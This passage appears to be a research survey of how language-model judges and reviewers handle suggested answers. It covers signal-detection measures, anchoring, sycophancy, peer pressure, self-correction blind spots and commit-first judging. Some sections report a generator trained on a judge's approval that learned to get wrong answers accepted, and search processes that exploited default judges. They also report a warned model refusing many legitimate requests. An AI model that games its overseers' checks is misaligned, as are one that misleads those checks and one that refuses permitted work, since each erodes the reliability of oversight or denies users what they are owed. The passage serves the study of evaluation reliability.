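A thorough-looking account led to more rejections of correct work here, although people often worry that it will lull an overseer into accepting errors. With the labelled and unlabelled cases combined, each step down the table multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44 (the odds are the probability of rejecting divided by the probability of accepting). Compared with no account, the odds were 1.40 times as high with the summary, 2.82 times with the walk-through and 2.71 times with the extra claim. Chen and colleagues infer from the levelling-off that claims of verification matter more than length. The levelling-off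 is weak evidence for this, because the last version is only one step longer than the walk-through.

With no labels, the false rejection rate of the overseer qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% without an account to 96% with the fullest one, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The rate rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, increases too small to distinguish from chance.

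Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false rejection to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.34). Without labels, about 60% of the reasons given for false rejections were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described, a reason that disappeared once the reviews were labelled. Much of the remaining false rejection came from treating a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. Even with labels, the false rejection rate of qwen3-next-80b rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew.

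That model's confidence gave no useful warning when it was wrong. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. Gemma-3-27b's averaged 75.6 and 91.3, so a user could at least have a person check its less confident rejections.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold and left discrimination intact. The increase in false rejections is clear, but the claim about discrimination rests on very few misses. Without labels, the overseers judged about 285 wrong recommendations at each level. They missed about four when there was no account and none when there was a detailed one. A perfect hit rate would make d′ infinite, so the researchers used a standard correction that adds half a rejection to the count and one to the number of trials. With this correction, d′ at a perfect hit rate depends on the number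 of trials. Ten times as many trials, again without a miss, would have raised d′ from 2.66 to about 3.3. Only a test with errors that overseers sometimes miss could show whether a thorough-looking account makes errors harder to spot.

### What moves the threshold

An account of someone else's checking made overseers stricter, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that a model's own finished review made it more lenient. The prompt included a completed exchange in which the model had audited and then repaired a solution to a different problem. This lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, and the rate fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings.

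To find out whether the models had become better judges, Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on faulty solutions. After correction for multiple tests, the change in c remained significant in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the change in d′ in none. However, the test for d′ is less sensitive. Both measures combine the uncertainty in z(H) and z(F), but c halves it, so the standard error of d′ is twice as large. The estimated change in d′ was slightly positive in all but two combinations, so the models' judgement may have improved slightly. The leniency also depends on the model. It reversed in one of two models that the researchers had already excluded for not responding to framing.

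Warnings are a more deliberate way to make a model careful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of genuine public information and of misinformation written by other models. They measured discrimination by AUC, the probability that a random genuine text gets a higher rating than a random generated one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, messages containing examples of misinformation moved the threshold by about 0.3 towards scepticism but changed the AUC by less than 0.005. An unrelated message had much the same effect.

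A plain warning did better on two of the three models, raising the AUC from 0.755 to 0.816 on Gemma-2-27B and from 0.672 to 0.713 on Llama. On GPT-OSS-20B, it mainly moved the threshold. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because an audit of 150 of the generated texts found 114 true and none verifiably false. The models may have become better at recognising generated text without becoming better at recognising falsehoods.

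In a second experiment, Kanaan and colleagues used 196 notices written to be false, each with a genuine counterpart, and asked models to act on them using simulated tools. The warning cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests the model completed from 89% to 48%. If every failure to act counts as a rejection, H rose from 71% to 93% and F from 11% to 52%, so d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. On the same notices, the warning improved the AUC of the credibility ratings for all five models tested. The models' ratings therefore separated false notices from genuine ones better, while Gemini's actions only became more cautious.

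Part of a model's apparent threshold for acting can be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues repeated their questions in reversed form, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant acting. Of 16 models, 12 were reluctant to act under both wordings. In the other four, most of the reluctance was a preference for answering "No". A test of suggested answers can use the same control by asking whether the answer is right in some prompts and whether it is wrong in others.

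Dong and colleagues also showed that the threshold can move with little change in discrimination. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal state that made the model more ready to act, then trained a copy of the model to imitate the altered version. In all four models they trained this way, the threshold moved towards acting without a significant change in discrimination, though in two of them a change could not be ruled out. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points. Training on the correct answers instead improved discrimination as well, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points.

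Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, can also move the threshold, but it can change the AUC too. The program divides every logit by the temperature before converting it to a probability, so a high temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the threshold moved, but the AUC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, and accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%.

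Temperature changed the answers themselves, so the models rated different material at each setting. The higher AUC reflects a wider spread of probabilities rather than a gain in knowledge.

Temperature has a different effect when the prompt supplies the candidate, because the candidate then stays the same at every temperature. In the earlier example of a one-letter verdict, the logits were 0.2 for True and 1.4 for False, so the probability of rejecting 418 is about 0.77 at a temperature of 1. It falls to 0.65 at a temperature of 2 and rises to 0.92 at 0.5. A higher temperature moves every such probability towards one half, which makes individual verdicts noisier and lowers the measured d′. To shift only the threshold, an experimenter can keep the temperature fixed and change the probability at which a candidate counts as rejected.

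### Where d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for wrong and correct candidates. Plotting z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds tests this, since equal variances give a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84. The models were rating their own answers, so slopes for supplied candidates may differ, but even a slope of 0.6 would make d′ change substantially with the threshold. Suppose z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6 × z(F). When the model rejects 5% of correct candidates, it rejects 58% of wrong ones and d′ is 1.86. When it rejects half of the correct candidates, it rejects 88% of the wrong ones and d′ is 1.20. The model seems to judge worse, although only its threshold has moved. The AUC does not assume equal variances, but it requires a graded score for each candidate, such as the probability of the word "False", instead of only a verdict.

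Dong and colleagues point out that c also depends on the items, because its zero lies halfway between the wrong and correct candidates in the particular test. Suppose a model rejects 10% of correct candidates. If the wrong candidates contain subtle errors and it rejects half of them, d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64, which looks lenient. If the errors are obvious and it rejects 98%, d′ is 3.34 and c is −0.39, which looks strict, even though the model applied the same threshold to both sets. Dong and colleagues solved this for their devices and rooms by using a rule to compute the strength of the evidence, which fixes a common zero. Such a rule is much harder to write for proofs or computer code.

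Pooling results from different kinds of question is also a problem, because a model may habitually reject answers to only some of them, as in *VerifierBench*. Suppose a model rejects every answer on a third of the tasks, and on the rest rejects 90% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Its pooled rejection rates are 93% and 37%, for a d′ of 1.84. That would be the score of a mediocre judge, but the model has a d′ of 2.93 on two-thirds of the tasks and doesn't discriminate at all on the others. Anyone relying on its verdicts would need to know which kind of task they had given it, so separate results for each kind of question are more useful than a single average.

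## When the model follows the suggestion

An experimenter can test whether a suggested answer affected the model's response by deleting the suggestion from the prompt and asking again. This is the simplest kind of ablation, the removal of part of an input or a model.

The experimenter has to compare the replies question by question, because averages can hide the effect of suggestions. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both with and without suggestions. It may have ignored every suggestion, or it may have gained 15 right answers from them and lost 15 that it had right without them. The most useful questions are those the model gets right alone but receives a wrong suggestion for, since it can evidently answer them without help. If it then gives the suggested answer, the suggestion is the likely cause.

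Luck is another possible cause, since a model may guess a question right once and miss it on the next attempt whatever the prompt contains. The two prompts also tend to differ in more than the candidate answer. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), four models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions alone and then reviewed each other's answers. As reviewers, they saw a justification with each answer and had different instructions from when they answered alone, so the comparison measures the difference between two whole procedures. To isolate the effect of the candidate answer, an experimenter needs a control that keeps the review prompt and changes only the answer inside it.

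### Two ways to measure a review

Zhang and Shrestha made this comparison with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 2,500 questions in mathematics, 2,500 in general knowledge, 832 in programming and 901 in reasoning, and a program graded every answer. They chose 48 pairs of models, some close in ability and some far apart. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's solutions, giving 96 review directions. The models used greedy decoding, so each had one fixed solo answer per question.

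Call the model that writes the candidate the generator. Let *g* be the generator's accuracy alone, *s* the accuracy of whichever model in the pair is stronger alone, and *f* the accuracy of the final answers after review. The two measures are

Δ<sub>G</sub> = *f* − *g* (the gain over the generator) and Δ<sub>S</sub> = *f* − *s* (the gain over the stronger model).

Studies of review usually report only Δ<sub>G</sub>, the gain over the generator, which can be misleading. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B alone got 40.9% of the questions right and Qwen3-8B alone got 80.6%. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solutions, about 74% of the final answers were right. That is 33.2 points higher than Llama's score but 6.4 points lower than Qwen's. Asking Qwen directly would have produced more correct answers with one model call instead of two. Zhang and Shrestha use "capability transfer" for cases where a reviewer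 supplies answers it could have given alone, and reserve "verification" for accuracy beyond what either model reaches alone.

Verification was rare by that standard. Only 9 of the 96 directions beat the stronger model by a statistically clear margin, and all 9 were in mathematics or general knowledge.

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that beat the stronger model alone | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
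| Average gain over the generator | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Final answer right when only the generator was right alone | 76% | 85% |
| Final answer right when only the reviewer was right alone | 40% | 17% |

A weaker reviewer clearly lowered the generator's accuracy in 22 of 48 directions. In the worst case, accuracy fell 12 points when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's programs. A weaker reviewer helped in eight directions, mostly when the two models had similar ability. Among pairs of similar ability, the helpful reviewers left the generator's right answers alone 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the harmful ones, but they were no better at getting their own right answers into the final result.

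### Which model was right alone

The last two rows of the table show why review fell short. On the questions that only the reviewer could answer alone, a reviewer that ignored the candidate would have been right every time. The stronger reviewers were right on 40% of them and the weaker ones on 17%. Most of their wrong answers matched the generator's (53% with a stronger reviewer and 65% with a weaker one), as anchoring predicts. In programming, no reviewer working alone wrote a program identical to the generator's, but the final program after review was identical to it 21% of the time.

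One of the questions asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Such a number must be the square of a prime *p*, because its divisors are then 1, *p* and *p*². Since 31² = 961 and 32² = 1,024, *p* can be any of the 11 primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B listed only the primes up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, listed all 11. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes could be "less than or equal to 31", but its list stopped at 29 and it answered 10.

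Qwen corrected the mistake in the bound but still repeated the list that came from it, so it neither simply copied the suggestion nor solved the problem again. Its review reads like a fresh solution, and someone who saw only that text might well count the two answers of 10 as independent confirmation.

The split also shows that nearly all of a stronger reviewer's average gain of 7.6 points was capability transfer. Questions that only the reviewer could answer alone contributed 8.4 points. Review lost 1.8 points on questions that only the generator could answer, and gained 0.9 on the rest. The reviewers still transferred less than half of what they could have.

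### The reviewer's own answer as a control

The reviewers might have dropped these answers on any second attempt, because the review prompt is longer and worded differently, and because the last row covers questions the reviewer got right the first time, sometimes by luck. To test this, Zhang and Shrestha kept the reviewer, the prompt and the questions the same but replaced the generator's answer with the reviewer's own solo answer.

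On 1,000 mathematical questions, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 254 that Ministral-8B missed. Qwen kept 253 of those answers when it reviewed its own solutions but only 157 when it reviewed Ministral's. In the other direction, Ministral correctly answered 22 questions that Qwen missed. It kept all 22 answers when it reviewed its own solutions but none after reading Qwen's, and it switched to Qwen's answer on 20 of them. A larger check on 11 directions found the same pattern.

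| Right answers that only the reviewer had | Kept in self-review | Kept after reading the generator's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (468) | 467 | 306 |
| General knowledge (493) | 449 | 218 |

Reviewers dropped few right answers in self-review (the middle column), even though it also involved a second pass, with the same prompt wording and the same luck on the first attempt. Together, these factors can explain at most those small losses, so the rest must come from the content of the candidate.

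The near-perfect figures for self-review cover only cases where the candidate answer was right, so a model that returned whatever it read would also have kept every answer. The figures are therefore not evidence of good judgement. Overall accuracy in self-review stayed within five questions of solo accuracy on each set of 500, so the models rarely corrected their own mistakes either. Both columns are consistent with a reviewer that tends to keep the answer it is given.

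The prompt told reviewers to retain a correct solution, but this instruction did not cause them to give up their own right answers. They kept even fewer of those answers when a different prompt dropped the instruction and told them to commit to their own answer first. The next section discusses why.

### Reasoning traces and frontier models

Most of these experiments ran with "thinking" switched off, so the models wrote no long reasoning trace before replying. In a small check, Zhang and Shrestha switched it on for Qwen3-8B and gave it 500 math questions. Working alone, the model got 482 right, up from 414 without thinking. When it reviewed answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the right answers that only it had, up from 77%, and only 3 of the 18 it lost became Llama's answer. When it reviewed answers from the stronger Qwen3-32B, it still lost 21 of 64 such answers, and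 14 of those became the larger model's answer. In both cases, its score after review was still about 3 points below its score alone. The check covered only one model and one kind of question, but it suggests that longer reasoning reduces anchoring on weak candidates more than on strong ones.

Zhang and Shrestha tested no closed frontier models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort on 116 recent programming problems. The reviewer could read the program but not run it.

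| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Again, no combination beats the stronger model alone, but anchoring does not seem to be the reason. GPT-5.5 would have scored 91.4% by returning Claude's programs unchanged, but it repaired 3 faulty programs and broke 13 working ones. Its final score was about the same whether it started from Claude's drafts or its own, which is consistent with it largely rewriting the drafts. The prompt's request to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs may have encouraged this. A review can therefore fail because the reviewer keeps too much of the candidate or because it replaces the candidate too readily, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with both models' solo answers.

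Zhang and Shrestha acknowledge another limit, which is that they define "verification" by outcome. Suppose a reviewer reads another model's working for 17 × 24, finds the faulty addition and returns 408. If the reviewer would also have answered 408 without seeing that working, their method counts this as capability transfer, even though the reviewer checked the candidate. A low Δ<sub>S</sub> shows that the checking added no accuracy, which is what a buyer of reviews cares about, but it doesn't show that the reviewers never checked anything.

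### Right and wrong peers

If models judged suggestions on their merits, right suggestions should affect their answers more than wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

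When a model's peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of its right answers that it abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When they all gave the right answer, the share of its wrong answers that it corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. The first increase is about two and a half times the second in percentage points.

This comparison overstates the difference. The baseline already favours the right answer by three votes to one, so changing to unanimous right peers adds only three votes for it, while changing to unanimous wrong peers removes all three and puts six behind one mistake. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed the group almost every time, correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right and abandoning 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong. But it had already corrected 55.6% in the baseline condition, which limited how much it could improve. Qu and colleagues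 add that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that answers without reasons may create doubt but not resolve it.

Another of their figures avoids both problems because it comes from the same initially wrong answers. Of these answers, 56.8% changed to the peers' option when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, compared with 51.5% when all six were right. On questions they couldn't answer alone, the models apparently followed the group about equally often whether or not it was right.

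Asking the models to reflect more didn't make them more selective. Adding a step in which they reconsidered their answers reduced harmful changes when peers were wrong from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced helpful changes when peers were right from 52.7% to 33.4%. The odds of changing fell by a little more than half in both cases. In the terms of the previous section, reflection raised the threshold for changing an answer but did little to improve discrimination.

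### The same error in the model's own text

Whether a model rejects a wrong answer can also depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In a simple example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies that this is wrong. When the user only asks the question and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, the model ends its turn without correcting the error.

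Tsui calculates the blind spot by dividing how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is in its own text by how often it does so when the same error is in the user's text, then subtracting the result from one. A model that recovers from 28% of errors in its own text and 80% of the same errors in the user's text would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning traces, on errors ranging from trivial slips to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

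The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, since they corrected the same ones in a user's text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Ordinary example replies almost never show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, while reasoning traces often do. Models trained on such traces had a small blind spot or none. One 70-billion-parameter model recovered from 91.6% of the errors in its own text on school mathematics problems and from 88.9% of those in the user's.

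The two versions differ in who seems to have made the error and in where the model begins. When the error is in the user's text, the model starts a new reply, while in the other version it continues a reply that already looks finished. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate these two factors. The errors are also artificial. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had really made into the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This fits Zhang and Shrestha's self-review results, where accuracy hardly changed when they presented the model's own answer as someone else's proposal. Many real mistakes seem to come from limits in the model's abilities, which moving the mistakes elsewhere in the prompt doesn't fix.

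### When following is the better policy

The most serious objection to calling these results failures is that a suggestion is evidence. Someone who gets 418 for a long calculation and hears 408 from a more reliable colleague has good reason to switch without redoing the calculation.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly alone, and suggestions come from a source that is right 90% of the time. Assume that the model and the source make independent errors and never give the same wrong answer to a question.

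| | Share of all questions | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63% | – |
| Only the source right | 27% | 73% |
| Only the model right | 7% | 19% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 3% | 8% |

If the model can't identify the questions it is likely to get wrong, its best policy is to adopt every suggestion, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%. But it then replaces its correct answer with a wrong one whenever the suggestion is wrong. On Zhang and Shrestha's split, this policy would score 0% in the row where weaker reviewers scored 17%, so a low score in that row doesn't prove bad judgement.

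The gain over the stronger model, Δ<sub>S</sub>, is a fairer test. It is zero for a weaker reviewer that always adopts the candidate and for a stronger reviewer that always ignores it. The actual reviewers averaged −1.6 and −3.1 points, so they did worse than if they had followed the simple policy for their position. But the prompt didn't identify the stronger model, so the reviewers had to estimate the generator's reliability from its text.

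The reviewers seem to have weighed some of the relevant evidence. Stronger reviewers kept more of their own right answers as their lead over the generator grew, by about 14 percentage points for every 10 points of difference in accuracy. Reviewers also kept their answer less often when their solo solution was long or their logits were low, both plausible signs of an unreliable answer. But the generator's confidence made no detectable difference.

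A model can be more accurate than both its source and its own unaided answers if it switches only when the suggestion is more likely to be right. Take multiple-choice questions with four options and a source that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. If the source is right with probability *r*, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 3*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 27 for a 90% source. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each. If the source suggests one of those three, that option's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:1, or 75%, and the model should switch. If the model is instead 98% sure of its own answer, with the other 2% spread evenly, the suggested option rises only to about 15%, and the model should keep its answer. Whenever the remaining probability is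 spread evenly, the model should switch if the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer.

Now suppose the 70% solver is right on 98% of one half of the questions and 42% of the other half, and can tell the halves apart. Its source of suggestions is 90% accurate on both. If the solver keeps its own answers in the first half and adopts the suggestions in the second, its accuracy is 94%, higher than its own 70% or the source's 90%. Zhang and Shrestha's measure would count this as verification, although the solver has not examined any of the suggestions.

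They built a similar selector, a small statistical classifier that chooses between the two models' solo answers using measurements such as token probabilities and answer lengths. It beat the stronger model by 1.2 points on average and the two forms of review by 4.2 and 2.7 points. It had an advantage over the reviewers because it was trained on questions with known answers, from which it could estimate how reliable each model was. Still, its success means that even a positive Δ<sub>S</sub> is only weak evidence that anything checked the candidate's reasoning.

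### How models weigh a source

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy about facts is a case of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising answers in light of new information. On this view, the model errs by giving the user's unsupported claim too much weight. They tested two GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models on questions the models had answered correctly, adding a sentence that favoured a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. When the user and a more credible source, such as a professor, backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the more credible source's option.

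Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the reply; in the other, it said that only an independent grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both, and separate questions confirmed that the models had understood who would see the reply. This counts against the idea that models follow users only to win their approval, although a habit learned by pleasing users in training might persist when the user won't see the reply.

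A model can give more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones and still give each the wrong weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this weight in three small reasoning models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and ran each prompt hundreds of times. For the two models they studied most closely, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the model choosing the suggested option by more than seven on average. A professor's opinion had a larger effect, and a friend's had about the same effect as the dog's.

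They then told these two models how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect. If the source is never right, the model should rule its suggestion out. Both models still moved towards the suggestion in each case. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models did respond to a professor who stated that the answer was not X, so they were not simply drawn to any letter in the prompt. These two models were not deferring rationally, though larger models may be better calibrated.

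A model can also go wrong by giving too little weight to its own answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe a model's final odds as its solo odds raised to some power, multiplied by a factor for the suggestion. Bayes' rule requires a power of 1. On arithmetic questions, they found powers between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured. The model in the earlier example is 98% sure, so it favours its own answer over the suggested one by 147 to 1. The 90% source's suggestion cuts those odds by a factor of 27, which still leaves more than 5 to 1 for the model's own answer. With a power of 0.4, the 147 shrinks to about 7, and the same factor of 27 makes the model switch. Guo and colleagues found powers close to 1 in their three models. Guo's group counted final answers after a written reasoning trace, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the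 answer probabilities directly, so the two results may reflect different stages of the same process.

### Judging the source or judging the answer

An experimenter can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the suggested answer by varying them independently. For 17 × 24, a source described as 90% accurate suggests 408 in some prompts and 418 in others, and so does a source described as 20% accurate. A model that judges only the source responds to the stated accuracy and accepts 408 and 418 equally often from the same source. If it accepts 408 more often, the answer itself also affects its response.

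That still doesn't show that the model examined the suggestion, because it may already have favoured 408 before reading it. To test this, the experimenter can choose a harder question on which the model, when given no suggestion, produces the right answer and one particular wrong answer equally often, say 30% of the time each. A model that only adds the weight it gives the source to its own prior opinion will accept the two equally often when they are suggested. If it accepts the right one more often, reading the suggestion must have led it to do something it doesn't do without one. The experimenter can also supply working with each suggested answer, keeping the source the same, to see whether an error in the working makes the model less likely to accept the answer.

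Even this design can miss a judgement if it records only final answers. Kawada and Kellis measured separately whether a model can judge a candidate and whether it uses that candidate when it has to answer. Some of their tasks were logic puzzles in which the model has to set variables to true or false without breaking any condition. Models that had correctly rejected a faulty assignment when asked only for a verdict adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when asked for a solution. Deference to a reliable source can't easily justify this, because one broken condition proves the assignment wrong whoever suggested it. A model that returns 418 may therefore be able to recognise that 418 is wrong, and an experimenter has to ask for the verdict as well as the answer to find out.

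## When the model solves the problem itself and compares

Many of the reviewers in the last section gave up their own right answer after reading a wrong one. One remedy is commit-first judging, in which the judge commits to its own answer before it uses the candidate and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Because the judge must always solve the question itself, its error rates depend on how often it can do so.

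### The error rates of a re-solver

Suppose the judge never sees the candidate. Let *t* be the right answer, *s* the judge's own answer and *c* the candidate. If *c* is wrong, the judge accepts it only when *s* = *c*, and then *s* is wrong too. So

P(accept | *c* wrong) = P(*s* = *c* | *c* wrong) ≤ P(*s* ≠ *t* | *c* wrong) = 1 − *a*,

where *a* is the judge's accuracy on the questions that come with wrong candidates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this the independence bound. A judge that answers independently accepts wrong candidates at most as often as it errs itself. If *c* is right, the judge rejects it whenever *s* is wrong, so its false rejection rate equals its error rate on the questions with correct candidates.

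A model that solves the problem itself rejects a correct suggestion whenever its own answer is wrong, but it accepts a wrong suggestion only when it reaches that same wrong answer. Its error rate is therefore the upper limit on how often it accepts a wrong suggestion. The re-solver in the earlier example rejects a correct 408 in 10% of runs but accepts 418 in only 4%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is right 70% of the time accepts 30% of wrong suggestions. With four options and errors spread evenly across the three wrong ones, it accepts 10%.

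The upper bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions where the candidate is wrong, which tend to be hard. Suppose a judge gets 93% of all questions right and one candidate in ten is wrong. If all of the judge's errors fall on the questions with wrong candidates, it fails 70% of those questions, and the upper bound is 0.70 instead of the 0.07 implied by its overall accuracy.

If a model reviews a suggested answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the two answers, its review cannot be more accurate than the answers it gives alone, and an ordinary program can often do the comparison. Language models used as judges seem to be similarly limited by their own ability, even when nobody tells them to solve the problem themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions they could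 answer themselves.

### Verdicts above the ceiling

If a judge is supposed to solve and match, but accepts wrong candidates more often than 1 − *a*, its verdicts cannot be independent of the candidates. Staying within this bound does not show that the judge solved the problem independently. A judge that rejects everything stays within it, and so does one whose rate of answering 418 rises from 4% to 9% when a colleague suggests it.

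Zhou applied the test to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. The wrong answers came from a copy of the model that Zhou had trained on the judge's approval. The training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed near 20%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so the ceiling is 0.07.

| What the judge did | Questions | False acceptance rate |
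|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer it was shown | 128 | 0.89 |
| Scored it under an instruction to solve the problem first and reject when uncertain | 128 | 0.719 |
| Wrote its own answer first with the candidate in view, and accepted only a match | 128 | 0.012 |
| Solved the problem without the candidate, and accepted only a match | 1,319 | 0.010 |

On the 128 questions, a rate of 0.012 is about one accepted error, so the third row is imprecise. The last row is based on more than a thousand wrong answers. In that condition, the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved similarly, with a false acceptance rate of 0.035 when it had to commit to its own answer first.

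Zhou concludes that the judge stayed anchored despite the recompute instruction, because 0.719 is ten times the ceiling. But the ceiling comes from a judge that had room to work through the problem. In Zhou's standard format, the judge had 256 tokens for a score for the answer, a score for the reasoning and then an explanation. Zhou describes the recompute instruction as an addition to this setup. If the judge wrote the fields in the order listed, it scored the answer before writing any working, even when told to recompute.

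The same model did much worse at solving the problems under similar restrictions, getting only about 30% of the 128 questions right when it had to give its final answer before its working. A judge with that solving accuracy would have a ceiling of about 0.70, close to the measured 0.719. So the recompute result doesn't show that the candidate corrupted a solution the judge would otherwise have found, because the judge may never have produced one. A fair test would measure solo accuracy with the same format and length limit as the verdicts.

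The judge did react to the candidates' text. On the same questions, it accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 89% afterwards. This fits Zhou's explanation that the training succeeded because the judge scores how plausible an answer looks.

### The pull of the candidate in nats

Zhou also turns the excess over the ceiling, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, into an amount of information. Suppose the judge settles on an answer and accepts a candidate only if it matches. It then settles on the wrong candidate with probability 0.719 on average when it sees the candidate, and at most 0.07 when it doesn't. The two distributions of answers must therefore differ by at least 0.649 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers.

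Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into relative entropy, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation. Because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, the average relative entropy is at least

2Δ² = 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats,

or about 1.2 bits. (A bit is the information in one fair coin toss, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

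Zhou presents 0.84 nats as a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much the candidate reveals about the judge's answer once the question is known. That inference doesn't hold in general. For example, a judge might solve every problem alone but copy any candidate it sees. If each question comes with only one wrong candidate, anyone who knows the question also knows the candidate, so the mutual information is zero even though Δ is 1. The 0.84 nats are a valid bound on how far the judge's answers move from its solo answers, which is more relevant to anchoring.

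Even that reading depends on the judge solving the problem and comparing its answer with the candidate. A judge could solve every problem correctly, then ignore its own solution and accept 72% of candidates at random. Its false acceptance rate would be 0.72, so the formula would again give more than 0.84 nats, even though the candidate had no effect on its solution. Zhou assumes that the judge follows the instructed procedure, but the output format gives reason to doubt that it did. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by having the judge write down its answers with and without seeing the candidate, then comparing the two sets.

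### The judge's own mistakes

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) examined whether evaluation software uses the procedure. Eight widely used frameworks supply 27 default judge configurations, which developers copy and adapt. Three are for subjective tasks, where there is no answer to commit to. None of the other 24 makes the judge commit first. Nine tell the judge to work the problem out with the candidate already in the prompt, and a shared typing error shows that all nine derive from one template. Thirteen supply a reference answer.

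Gozel then tested one of these configurations on four small programming tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. A search process generated 96 programs per run, favouring those that scored well with the judge and on visible tests. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. The table counts the programs that scored high but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each kind.

| Task | Default judge | Judge commits first |
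|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the faulty programs merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. The default judge pointed to the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave that behavior as a reason for a perfect score. So the judge examined the program closely but accepted it because it had the requirement wrong.

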